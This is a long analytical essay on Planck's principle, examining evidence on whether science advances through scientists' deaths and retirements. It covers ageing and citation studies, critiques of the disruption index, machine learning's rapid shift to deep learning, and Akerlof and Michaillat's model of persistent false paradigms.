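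The first argument justifies control only while a field is young, and stars often remain in charge long after that. It also requires the field's shared assumptions to be roughly right, because otherwise the same control protects the mistake. The second argument depends on how much scientists care about control compared with discovery, priority and fame, which they would receive anyway. Unlike a star's control, a patent also expires on a known date. The study tests neither argument, but researchers could test the first by checking whether a death does more harm in a new subfield than in an old one, as the argument predicts.

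### Corrected or redirected

Planck's claim was about truth, so it matters whether newcomers corrected a subfield or only redirected it. Correction means researchers give up a belief because someone has shown it to be false, while redirection means they take up other methods, sources or problems, whether or not their earlier beliefs were mistaken.

High citation counts can reflect new ideas or simply attention. Researchers cite a paper because it refutes something, but also because it offers a convenient technique or belongs to a fashionable area. The physicists who cited superstars most received many more citations but were not clearly more innovative.

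The newcomers' citations are more informative. The increase in their papers came from those that cited none of the subfield's earlier work. A paper that refutes an earlier result normally cites it, so the newcomers seem to have taken the subfield in a new direction rather than corrected its mistakes. Papers citing the star did increase somewhat, but since papers citing the subfield did not, many of them were probably drawing on the star's work on other topics.

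This estimate does not rule out the correction of errors. The interval for papers citing the subfield runs from a fall of 10 percent to a rise of 6 percent, which is compatible with a few refutations. A field may need only one good refutation to abandon an error, and counting papers is a poor way to detect it.

In Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019), Azoulay says the changes are probably closer to what Kuhn called normal science, in which a consensus shifts gradually. He does not claim that the newcomers overturned anything. The psychologist Dean Simonton replies in the same article that it is still significant if even normal science depends on whether particular stars are present.

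A direct test would start with specific claims instead of papers. Researchers could take findings that later work has shown to be false and compare how long they took to disappear from the literature in subfields whose star had died and in those whose star was still alive. If deaths help to correct errors, the false findings should disappear sooner where the star had died.

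## What happens when senior scientists stay longer

In 1994 a change in US law stopped universities from making professors retire at 70, and some stayed on. If leading scientists hold back their fields for as long as they are active, American research should then have become slower to take up new ideas than research in countries where professors still had to retire. Four researchers reported in *Science* in 2026 that something like this had happened. Critics reject both the finding and the way the researchers measured scientific change.

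### An exemption that expired

Congress banned compulsory retirement for most American workers in the *Age Discrimination in Employment Amendments of 1986*, but section 6 let colleges go on retiring tenured professors at 70 until December 31, 1993. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, a University of Chicago article about the 2026 study, wrongly attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling, and the study's critics repeat the mistake.

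Congress allowed the delay partly because some people had a worry close to Planck's. They feared that if professors stayed on, universities could not hire new ones, "who are traditionally a source of new ideas", as the National Research Council (1991) put it in *Ending Mandatory Retirement for Tenured Faculty*. Senator Daniel Moynihan said that universities had expanded so fast since the late 1950s that a "bulge" of professors would stay in their jobs until the end of the century, even if they had to retire at 70.

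The law clearly affected professors who reached 70. Retirement rates at 70 and 71 fell by two-thirds, to about the rate at 69, according to Ashenfelter and Card, in *Did the elimination of mandatory retirement affect faculty retirement?* But only half of those working at 65 were still working at 69, both before and after the change, according to Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?* Some universities had never set a compulsory retirement age, and others made exceptions.

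Later retirement had only a small effect on the average age of US scientists. Blau and Weinberg (2017), in *Why the US science and engineering workforce is aging rapidly*, found that the mean age of US scientists with doctorates rose from 45.1 in 1993 to 48.6 in 2010. In their model, later retirement explains 8 percent of the rise, or about three and a half months, and the ageing of the baby-boom generation explains most of it. Their figures include scientists in industry and government, so the effect within universities was probably larger.

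Retirement seems to have mattered more in chemistry departments, where the mean age of professors rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010. But Fons-Rosen and colleagues attribute half of that rise to slower hiring. In the 1960s these departments hired three people for each one who retired, and that large group then grew older together as hiring slowed.

### Older scientists cite older work

The *Science* study is Cui, Lin and colleagues' *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (2026). They examined 12.5 million scholars who had each published at least three papers, and measured career age from each scholar's first publication. The average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month with each additional career year. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before that scientist's first publication, according to Pittwire (2026), the University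 of Pittsburgh's news site.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), Cui, Wu and Evans reported that the average reference was eight years old at the start of a scientist's career and twelve after forty years. References in science as a whole have also been getting older, so some of this increase would happen to anyone who stayed long enough. But individual scientists' references aged faster than the general trend in every discipline. Mathematicians cited the oldest work, about thirteen years old on average, and computer scientists the newest, at about seven.

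Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because a beginner has no old papers of their own to cite. If a tenth of a scientist's references are to their own papers, spread evenly over the career so far, each extra career year makes those papers half a year older on average and the whole list 0.6 months older. In any count that includes self-citations, this alone could produce more than half of the observed effect. Old references also don't show that a scientist resists new ideas. Cui and colleagues attribute the mathematicians' habits to slow change in methods of proof, which keeps older work useful. Still, Packalen and Bhattacharya's study of biomedical articles, which tracked new terms instead of citations, also suggests that scientists take up new ideas less as their careers go on.

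Senior scientists may also influence what other people cite. Cui and colleagues compared the reference lists of preprints with those of the published versions, and concluded that older reviewers steer authors toward older work. This is useful evidence about how senior scientists use their position, because the study of scientists' deaths had no data on peer review. But a reviewer who asks for an older reference is not necessarily keeping anyone out, since the authors may have overlooked it.

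James Evans, one of the four authors, made a stronger claim to Steimer, that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". His evidence that they fight new ideas is a count of critical citations. In the 2022 version, the share of papers with at least one such citation rose by about 15 percent over thirty career years, and these citations were disproportionately to papers by younger scientists. That version counted any citation that contrasted or compared two pieces of work as critical, although scientists often compare results without hostility. For a later dataset, the team labelled 20,000 sentences by hand using a narrower definition, which still included sentences that only express a different view.

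Cui and colleagues also reported in the 2022 version that fewer new topics appeared each year in fields with a larger share of scientists twenty or more years into their careers. An older workforce usually preceded the slowdown rather than following it. This order fits the idea that older scientists slow a field, but a funding cut could produce the same order by first stopping recruitment and then reducing new projects. They wrote that they could not identify the cause.

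### What the disruption index measures

Cui and colleagues call a paper novel if it combines earlier work in a new way and disruptive if it replaces earlier work. They found that as scientists aged, their papers became more novel and less disruptive. "Aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently," co-author Lingfei Wu told Pittwire. The novelty result is disputed. Baten (2025) analysed 28 million articles and found that teams with more beginners produced papers that were more disruptive and also combined earlier work in more unusual ways.

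The result on disruption depends on the disruption index. To calculate it for a given paper, researchers sort later papers into three groups:

- **Nᵢ** cite the paper but none of its references.
- **Nⱼ** cite the paper and at least one of its references.
- **Nₖ** cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

The score runs from −1 to 1, and Cui and colleagues take a high value as a sign that the paper replaced the work it built on.

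Suppose five later papers cite only the paper in question, two cite it together with one of its references, and three cite only its references. The score is (5 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.3. Now suppose the paper had also cited a popular methods paper. Two of the five papers in the first group cite that methods paper too, and so do 90 otherwise unrelated papers.

| Reference list | Nᵢ | Nⱼ | Nₖ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
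| Original | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| With the methods paper added | 3 | 4 | 93 | −0.01 |

In both cases, the paper makes the same contribution and seven later papers cite it, but one extra reference wipes out its score.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, found this problem in 47 million papers. The average disruption score drops steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 items, then stays near zero. The same pattern appears in citation networks they scrambled at random, where no paper can have disrupted anything. An influential 2019 study co-written by Wu and Evans reported that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. When Huang and Xie removed references at random until all team sizes had equally long lists, the result reversed.

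Huang and Xie did not examine age, but the same problem could affect findings about it. Cui and colleagues followed 64,385 scientists with careers of at least forty years and found that the chance of producing a paper among the most disruptive 10% fell sharply with career age in every field. Anyone with a forty-year career by 2020 had started by 1980, when reference lists were shorter. Their scores would have fallen even if their work had not changed, unless the comparison adjusts for publication year and the length of the reference list.

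Following the same people does have an advantage, because comparing young scientists with different, older ones can hide a decline with age. Many weak researchers leave early, so the older scientists in such a comparison are the ones who lasted. The economist Gerald Marschke, whom SciTechDaily quotes on his own study of this attrition, says that older scientists have stood the test of time but are on average past their best.

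The index also does badly at picking out famous discoveries. In *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) calculated how often a randomly chosen prize-winning or otherwise honoured paper scores higher than a randomly chosen other paper. Guessing would give 50 percent. The disruption index averaged 47 percent over five sets of honoured papers, ranging from 25 percent for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year to 63 percent for work behind the Turing Award in computing. Citation counts averaged 95 percent. The test is imperfect because prizes reward influence, and a paper can be influential without displacing earlier work. But a measure of scientific revolutions should probably identify Nobel-winning papers more reliably than the disruption index, which scored 53 percent on them.

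### Are Iraq and Nigeria the most disruptive countries?

Cui and colleagues also compared countries, and reported that those with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than the United States or Britain. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), two sociologists in Quebec, replied in June with *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They used the study's own data to identify the countries left unnamed in its published chart, and found that Iraq came first and Nigeria second.

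| Country | Papers with a positive score | Average career age of authors |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 57.5% | 5.2 years |
| Nigeria | 56% | 5.5 years |
| China | 26.9% | 5.4 years |

India ranked 26th and China 66th. Age can't explain the gap between Iraq and China, because their scientists had been publishing for about the same length of time. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged 1,836 papers, and the ten lowest-scoring averaged 27,196. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index reflects local citation habits, perhaps because researchers in small research systems cite national literature instead of internationally known work.

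Gaps in the data may also contribute. OpenAlex, the database Cui and colleagues used, does not count references to works outside its collection. If it contains none of the works a paper cites, Nⱼ and Nₖ are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Countries whose journals are poorly covered could easily get high scores as a result.

Larrègue and Gingras object more broadly that nobody has shown that this citation pattern means one idea has replaced another. A paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers cite or bypass it. The pattern may also mean different things in different disciplines. Sociologists still cite Marx and Durkheim heavily, and it is debatable whether that holds sociology back.

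The ranking is strong evidence against using the index to compare countries, but weaker evidence against the finding on career age, because citation habits and database coverage probably change little from year to year for a scientist who stays in one country and one field.

### What declines with age

Evans had already co-written a paper that changes what a high score means. Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, divide citations into three types according to what else the citing paper cites:

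- A **foundational** citation appears alongside work that built on the cited paper.
- An **extensional** citation appears mainly alongside work that the cited paper itself built on.
- A **generalizing** citation appears with neither, as when a biologist uses a piece of statistical software and cites only the article that introduced it.

About 74 percent of the citations that the disruption index treats as disruptive are generalizing. In most of these cases the cited paper has not displaced earlier work, because the people who use it would not have cited its predecessors anyway. Reviews, tools and software score well on this measure. Foundational citations are closer to what Planck meant, and they identify Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index does.

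Fang and Evans reanalysed several earlier findings in this way, including the one on ageing. Much of what had looked like disruption was generalization, although the result for career age only partly fits that interpretation. So a fall in disruption with age could mean that older scientists open up fewer new lines of research, which would support Planck, or that they make fewer tools for other people to use, which would not.

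The decline also varies a good deal between scientists. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, which shares two authors with the *Science* paper, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists move into new fields as they publish. They fitted F ∼ N^β, where N is the number of papers a scientist has written and F is the number of fields those papers cover. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so ten times as many papers took him into about five times as many fields. For the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi, who had a β of 0.23, the same increase in papers meant only 1.7 times as many fields.

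Among 87,419 scientists with long careers, disruption scores fell with age in every group. But those who ranged most widely started with higher scores, and late in their careers they still scored about as high as narrow specialists did at the start of theirs. They also published fewer papers a year. Lin and colleagues suggest that repeatedly being newcomers to a field makes these scientists less attached to the literature they trained on. Similarly, most of the people who moved into the dead stars' subfields were established scientists from elsewhere.

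This result has the same weakness as the others, since Lin and colleagues measured innovation with the disruption index. Their wide-ranging scientists wrote more papers alone, and Huang and Xie found that single-author papers tend to have the shortest reference lists, which raises the disruption score. The study also does not establish that moving between fields keeps a scientist inventive, because people who still have new ideas at sixty may be the ones who move.

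The evidence on scientists' citation habits is firmer because it does not depend on the index. In the 2022 version of the ageing study, scientists who changed topic, moved to another institution or worked with younger co-authors cited newer literature than those who did not. Some of this is automatic, since a new topic comes with its own literature, but it suggests that age alone does not explain the drift toward older work.

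### The comparison with Britain

To test the effect of the 1994 change, Cui and colleagues compared the age of references in American and British papers between 1989 and 1999. This is a difference-in-differences comparison with only one country on each side. They concluded that the end of mandatory retirement had caused a lasting shift toward citing older literature in the United States.

Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of professors who had escaped compulsory retirement grew each year, so a real effect should have started small.

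Their longer series cast more doubt on the comparison. In data going back to 1974, references were getting older in both countries well before the law changed in 1994, with no visible break that year. In OpenAlex, the small gap between the two countries began to open around 1989, about five years before American professors gained the right to stay, so the comparison may attribute an existing trend to the law. In Web of Science, another citation database, the average reference between 1995 and 2024 was almost the same age in both countries, at 10 years in American papers and 9.9 in British ones.

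Larrègue and Gingras also note that the two countries' series have a correlation of 0.97. That adds little, because two rising lines will be highly correlated even if one rises slightly faster than the other.

The effect is also implausibly large. If references get one month older with each year of an author's career, references in American papers would become 0.3 years older only if the average American author had aged about three and a half years more than the average British one. By Blau and Weinberg's figures, the mean age of American scientists rose by about that much between 1993 and 2010 from all causes. Later retirement accounted for only about three and a half months of the rise, which should make references eight or nine days older. If the whole effect fell on universities, which employed about four in ten of these scientists, references there would be three weeks older. For the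 effect to reach 0.3 years, senior professors must also have changed what everyone else cited, and this indirect influence must have been several times as large as the direct one. Cui and colleagues do report that older scientists influence their teams and the authors they review, but such a large influence within five years is hard to believe.

Larrègue and Gingras add that France, Germany and Switzerland still make professors retire, yet score no higher on disruption than the United States. Because they reject the disruption index, they can't use this comparison to prove that retirement rules make no difference, but it does mean that Cui and colleagues' own measure doesn't support compulsory retirement. According to Steimer, Cui and colleagues recommend that policymakers assess how retirement norms affect the age of fields and their patterns of innovation, which is milder than calling for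 compulsory retirement to be brought back.

Cui and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply on retirement by early December 2026. The closest is a defence of the disruption index by Lin, Yang and Wu in the dispute over team size. They object that Huang and Xie's alternative index also depends on the length of the reference list, but in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues confirm this and find that the dependence is stronger than in the disruption index. The defence therefore weakens the case for the alternative but does not fix the disruption index, which the ageing study used.

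The finding that scientists cite older work as they age holds up despite these criticisms, though self-citation may explain some of it. The evidence for a fall in disruption is much weaker, and there is no good evidence that the 1994 change slowed American science. But the lack of a visible break in 1994 does not show that long careers are harmless, because the law kept only a small number of professors in post, mostly in their seventies, and they could have held back particular fields without noticeably changing a national average. Some American universities had no compulsory retirement age before 1994, and comparing their departments with those at universities that did would be a better test than comparing the United States with Britain.

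## How machine learning changed course while its leaders were still at work

Machine learning adopted deep learning in a few years rather than a generation, and many established researchers went on publishing throughout. A field can therefore change direction before its leaders have gone.

Machine learning is the study of programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In the 2000s its leading methods came from statistics. A support vector machine, for instance, sorts examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them, and mathematicians could prove limits on its error rate on new cases. In computer vision, researchers usually chose which edges or textures to measure in a picture themselves, and left only the final sorting to the learning method.

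Deep learning uses neural networks, in which data pass through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the network gives the right answers, so nobody has to design the features. Neural networks date from the 1950s, but by the early 2000s they had fallen out of favour. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based largely on interviews, reports that they were slow and hard to train, and that no theorem guaranteed that training would find the best solution.

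Neural network researchers also faced open gatekeeping. The leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, also neural network researchers, tell this story in a later prologue to their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*.

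### Why AlexNet's result was hard to dismiss

That paper describes AlexNet, the network that changed researchers' minds. AlexNet competed in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs. Every team could train on the same 1.2 million labelled pictures, in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses about each test picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

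AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. With some 150,000 test pictures, luck could have changed either figure by only a fraction of a percentage point. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so no team could tune its program to the answers. Many accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 16.4 percent, its result without extra training pictures from outside the contest, but the gap is still about ten points. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also published their code.

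Sceptics still had reasonable questions, such as whether the method could locate several objects in one picture and whether other laboratories could repeat the success. They checked, and within a year or two the answer to both was clearly yes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks of this type, as did almost all teams in 2014. The winning error rate fell to 6.7 percent in 2014 and 2.25 percent in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

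This shift was even faster than the geologists' switch to plate tectonics, and far too fast for deaths or retirements to explain. The challengers were not all young. Geoffrey Hinton was 64, though his two co-authors were graduate students.

### Who kept to their old topics

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, looked at how the field's established researchers responded. They followed 5,359 scientists who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. They recorded their papers at both conferences up to 2022. In computer science, a conference paper counts as a full publication.

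Bao and colleagues measured persistence by comparing the titles and abstracts of a scientist's papers in one year with those of the same person's earlier papers. A language model trained on scientific literature turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for related papers. The team compared equal numbers of old and new papers, repeated the random selection 1,000 times, and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 100. The mean score was 41.

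High persistence is a poor measure of resistance to the new methods, because the score depends on how far scientists moved from their own past work in any direction. A researcher who gave up support vector machines for deep learning gets a low score, but so does one who gave up deep learning for something else. A neural network specialist who carried on as before gets a high score. Scientists whose early work was already close to deep learning were, if anything, slightly more persistent after 2013.

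Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful scientists and established teams adapted more slowly. Among successful scientists, this applies mainly to prolific ones. Each additional paper in one year went with a persistence score 3.2 points higher in the next, while moving from the bottom of the citation ranking to the top went with a rise of only 1.5 points. Scientists also stayed closer to their earlier work when they published in large teams or with frequent coauthors. These estimates pool data from 2003 to 2022, so they don't show whether successful scientists became more reluctant to change once deep learning arrived.

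The way the score is calculated may also explain part of the link with output. If it compares the combined text of several papers, differences between individual papers average out. Five new papers will then look more like five old ones than a single new paper looks like a single old one, and this alone will make productive scientists seem persistent. Bao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure based on the mix of topics in each year's papers, but it also pools a scientist's papers before comparing them.

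### More papers, lower citation rank

To estimate how persistence affected impact, Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's more and less persistent years. They adjusted for the calendar year, the previous year's results and the number, standing and familiarity of the co-authors. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations, from 0 to 100, against those of other papers at the same conference that year.

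Before 2013, persistence had no detectable connection with citation rank. From 2013 on, a persistence score 10 points higher went with a citation rank 1.8 points lower. A fairly typical difference in persistence, about 15 points, went with a 2.7-point difference in rank. Ten more points of persistence also went with 0.28 more papers a year from 2013 on, compared with 0.23 before. Scientists in the middle of the sample published about 1.6 papers a year.

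Persistence has a modest effect on citations, by itself accounting for only about 0.4 percent of the variation in a scientist's citation rank. There was no sign of this effect from 2013 to 2015, when contest entrants were already changing over, but it grew to 2.8 points by 2022.

Scientists who kept to their topics were not clearly worse off. Those with persistence scores between 60 and 70 published about one more paper a year than those with scores between 30 and 40, but their papers ranked 4.3 points lower. If each paper counts in proportion to its rank, the more persistent group has the higher total. Many incumbents could therefore leave their research much as it was and keep their place at the leading conferences.

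### Scientists who left the conferences

The data for each year include only scientists who published at NeurIPS or ICML that year. Their number fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, then rose to 841 by 2022. If the missing scientists had adapted and failed, leaving them out would make adaptation look better than it was.

Much of the fall would have happened without deep learning. Everyone in the sample had published at least once by 2012, and nobody could join it afterwards. A graduate student who published one paper in 2012 and then took a job elsewhere adds to both the peak and the fall. The largest fall came in 2013, only months after AlexNet was presented, which is very early for a new method to have driven people out.

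Bao and colleagues handled the problem in three ways. First, they checked who left. The leavers had mostly published less, been cited less and had shorter careers than the scientists who stayed, but had not been clearly more or less persistent before 2013. Second, they counted citations from outside the two conferences, and found that the leavers' older papers received fewer than the older papers of those who stayed. Third, they put the leavers back into the data under different assumptions about how they would have done. The table gives the change in citation rank after 2013 for each 10 points of persistence.

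| Version | Change in rank | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −1.8 | −2.8 to −0.8 |
| Leavers keep their earlier citation rank | −1.9 | −2.7 to −1.1 |
| Leavers have a citation rank of zero | +0.5 | −0.4 to +1.5 |
| Adding papers from the new deep learning conference | −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 |
| The same, but ranking papers only against others on their topic | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.3 |

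Assuming that leavers had no impact removes the penalty. Bao and colleagues reasonably call this an extreme case, because many leavers were still being cited. But the milder assumption, that leavers would have done as well as before, may be too optimistic. Someone who tried deep learning in 2014 and had every paper rejected would disappear from the data, and no one could infer this from their habits before 2013. The checks make it unlikely that departures explain the whole result, but they don't rule out that adaptation was riskier than it looks.

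The people who disappeared from the leading conferences were mostly junior and little cited. This also weakens Bao and colleagues' broader suggestion that the shift created openings for lower-status scientists, much as the deaths of stars did for outsiders.

### What caused the lower citations

Bao and colleagues write that none of their designs can establish that persistence lowered anyone's citations. But they found no sign that more and less persistent scientists were already diverging before 2013. They also tested whether persistent scientists were cited less because interest in their topics was fading. Judging by the last two rows of the table, fading interest accounts for about a fifth of the penalty.

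Timing is harder to rule out. Scientists probably change direction when they have a promising idea or a skilled new collaborator, and their new papers may do well because of the idea or the collaborator. Someone who had moved to deep learning without either might have gained nothing.

Comparing different scientists gives a weaker result. Bao and colleagues matched 926 scientists who were persistent after 2013 with 926 who were not but had similar records before then. The persistent scientists published 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the study gives stronger evidence that a scientist's departures from old work were well received than that persistent scientists lost standing to adaptable ones.

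### Growth in place of exit

A growing field can change direction even if nobody leaves and nobody changes their mind. Suppose 20 of a field's 100 researchers use a new method. The field then grows to 400 without anyone leaving or switching methods, and nine in ten of the newcomers use the new one. It now has 290 users, nearly three quarters of the field, even though the number of researchers who don't use it has risen from 80 to 110.

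Something like this seems to have happened in machine learning, along with real conversions. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates from 90,000 papers at leading AI conferences and found that work on neural networks took off in 2013. Work on the rival methods stayed roughly level, so its share shrank as the field grew. Bao and colleagues followed only people who had published before 2013, so their data can't show how much of the change came from newcomers.

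If a field grows fast enough, newcomers can outnumber the opponents of a new approach long before those opponents die. But growth does not explain why newcomers preferred deep learning, or why so many experienced vision researchers adopted it within two years.

### A test that both sides accepted

Researchers were using shared tests long before 2012. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts of a public benchmark: a defined problem, a standard dataset with part set aside for evaluation, a measure of success, and a public ranking. A referee cannot dispute a paper's position in such a ranking, even when rejecting the paper for offering no insight.

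AI had already changed direction this way once. In 1987 the US defence research agency DARPA tested two speech recognition programs on recordings that neither had been trained on. One followed rules written by experts, and the other used a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, and the following year, with five more teams competing, it won easily. Koch and Peterson argue that the result settled a dispute that years of debate had not. Statistical learning thus rose partly because of the same kind of contest that later led to its decline.

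The machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks the community might have taken many more years to embrace it. But a clear win was not enough by itself. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), Dotan and Milli point out that the field hardly changed after Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012.

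They think ImageNet had more influence than an older, better established contest partly because of its size. The older contest had about 20,000 pictures in 20 categories. Deep networks do best with a lot of data and computing power, so researchers who accepted ImageNet as the important test also accepted conditions that favoured deep learning. This is a good reason to doubt that AlexNet proved deep learning better in general, but it is a weaker objection to the result itself. Nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and the supporters of other methods who competed in those years evidently thought the contest worth winning.

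Benchmarks can also narrow a field too much. Once publication depended mainly on accuracy on standard tests, the safest plan for researchers was to make small improvements to the current best method. Koch and Peterson describe the result as a monoculture, in which methods that were easier to explain or needed less data received little attention. And if a test measures the wrong thing, researchers who trust it will move just as quickly in the wrong direction.

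### A new conference and quick rewards

In May 2013 LeCun and Yoshua Bengio held the first International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They explained that researchers interested in the subject had "no common venue" (Bengio and LeCun, 2013, *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*). At ICLR these researchers no longer had to persuade referees that neural networks were worth studying.

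ICLR's founders were insiders. Only 65 of the 5,359 scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues submitted papers to the first ICLR, but they accounted for two thirds of the submissions. The newcomers who followed the deaths of star life scientists were mostly outsiders. ICLR probably did more to spread deep learning than to help it break through, because NeurIPS had already published the AlexNet paper. Over the following decade, the topics at NeurIPS and ICML grew steadily more like those at ICLR.

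Corporate investment shifted faster than academic prestige. Google soon hired Hinton, Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start a research laboratory, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. These companies could use a better image recogniser immediately and did not need a grant panel's approval. The citation penalty for persistence did not appear until about 2016.

Challengers also needed little money. Krizhevsky and his co-authors trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, using pictures that were free to researchers. Nobody who disliked neural networks could stop them, whereas incumbents can block a challenger who needs their equipment, patients or data.

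### Fields without a decisive test

A field could have new conferences and generous funders but no decisive tests. Before 1987, AI had plenty of money and few such tests, and Koch and Peterson's account of that period suggests that whether a field changes course depends heavily on having them.

Researchers split into camps around a few leading figures. John McCarthy believed that machines should reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky believed that intelligence would emerge from many simple parts. They began as close colleagues at MIT, then McCarthy left and founded his own camp at Stanford. Neither could show that the other was wrong, because both worked on toy problems chosen to suit their own ideas. When camps cannot settle their disagreements, a new conference gives challengers a place to present their work, but it may leave the old camp as confident as before.

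Money went to people with established reputations. DARPA's policy was to fund people instead of projects, and for decades it gave a few elite groups large grants with little oversight. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched how confident the speakers seemed and how other grant holders reacted. Funders like these can move quickly, but they have no good way to tell which challenger deserves the money.

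Criticism from an eminent figure could do lasting damage. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a proof that simple neural networks could not solve a certain class of problems. The proof was correct but did not apply to networks with more layers, yet interest in the whole approach collapsed and did not recover until the 1980s. The field had no shared test on which a better network could have shown that its conclusion was too broad.

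Geologists accepted plate tectonics without a formal contest, but they had observations that counted against the old view no matter who made them. In a field with neither, researchers have to judge new work by asking people they trust, and those are often the people whose views the work disputes.

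## A model in which a false theory outlives its supporters

In a field without decisive tests, the people who judge new work often also decide who gets a job. The economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat modeled such a field over many generations. They took Planck literally and assumed that established scientists never change their minds, and that a theory gains ground only as scientists leave and others replace them. Even so, a false theory can win and remain dominant long after its original supporters have gone.

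Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, took the idea for their model from experiments on flour beetles, treating tenured scientists as the adults and candidates for tenure as the eggs. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of the beetle in jars of flour. Either species could live indefinitely in a jar alone, but when they shared one, one species always died out, sometimes the one that did better alone. Adult beetles eat eggs, and they eat more of the other species' eggs than of their own, so a species that got ahead tended to get further ahead.

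### The equations

Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, the journal version, imagine a field with two theories. They call them Better and Worse, because neither has to be exactly right, but "true" and "false" will do as shorthand. Nobody in the field knows which is which. At time *t*, B(t) tenured scientists hold the true theory and W(t) hold the false one, so the share who hold the true theory is

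σ(t) = B(t) / [B(t) + W(t)].

The other symbols are:

- **λ** is the rate at which each tenured scientist trains students. Students take over their adviser's theory and keep it for life.
- **δ** is the rate at which tenured scientists retire or die.
- **α** is the chance, absent bias, that an evaluator turns down a candidate who holds the true theory.
- **1 − β** is the chance, absent bias, that an evaluator turns down a candidate who holds the false theory. This is the power of the tenure test. β is therefore the chance that such a candidate gets tenure.
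- **ε** is the strength of the bias, between 0 and 1.

The true theory leads to better research on average, so α is smaller than 1 − β. Luck and skill also matter, so some supporters of the true theory fail and some supporters of the false one succeed.

One tenured scientist, picked at random, decides each case and favours candidates who share his theory:

| | Evaluator holds the true theory | Evaluator holds the false theory |
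|---|---|---|
| Chance of turning down a true-theory candidate | (1 − ε)α | (1 + ε)α |
| Chance of promoting a false-theory candidate | (1 − ε)β | (1 + ε)β |

Since a share σ of the evaluators hold the true theory, the average chances are

α̂(σ) = α[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)]

β̂(σ) = β[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)].

Each camp grows as its students get tenure and shrinks as its members leave. The growth rates are

g_B = λ[1 − α̂(σ)] − δ

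g_W = λβ̂(σ) − δ.

The share holding the true theory rises when the first rate is larger. Writing σ̇ for the speed at which σ changes,

σ̇ = σ(1 − σ)(g_B − g_W) = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ),

where

J(σ) = 1 − α̂(σ) − β̂(σ) = 1 − (α + β)[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)].

J is the Youden index, a measure that doctors use to rate diagnostic tests. In the model, it is the success rate of true-theory candidates minus that of false-theory candidates. Everything else in the equation for σ̇ is positive as long as both camps exist, so the sign of J alone determines which way the field moves.

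J increases with σ, because a field with more supporters of the true theory has more evaluators who favour it. Its lowest value is J(0) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β). If even that is not negative, the true theory gains ground from any starting point. Rearranging gives the condition

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

Power must therefore exceed α by about 9 percentage points when the bias is 10 percent and by about 17 points when it is 20 percent.

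If power falls short of this, J is negative when σ is small and positive when σ is large. It changes sign at

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − (α + β))/(α + β) · 1/ε].

A field that starts above σ* converges to the true theory, and one that starts below it converges to the false theory. In the 2017 version, evaluators add or subtract a fixed ε instead of a percentage, and the true theory is sure to win if ε is at most half of 1 − α − β.

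### Strong tests and weak tests

Suppose that evaluators would reject half of the candidates who hold the true theory if there were no bias (α = 0.5), and that the bias is 20 percent. The true theory is then certain to win if power is at least 67 percent, as it is in a field with strong tests, where power is 80 percent. In a field with weak tests, power is 55 percent and σ* is 37 percent.

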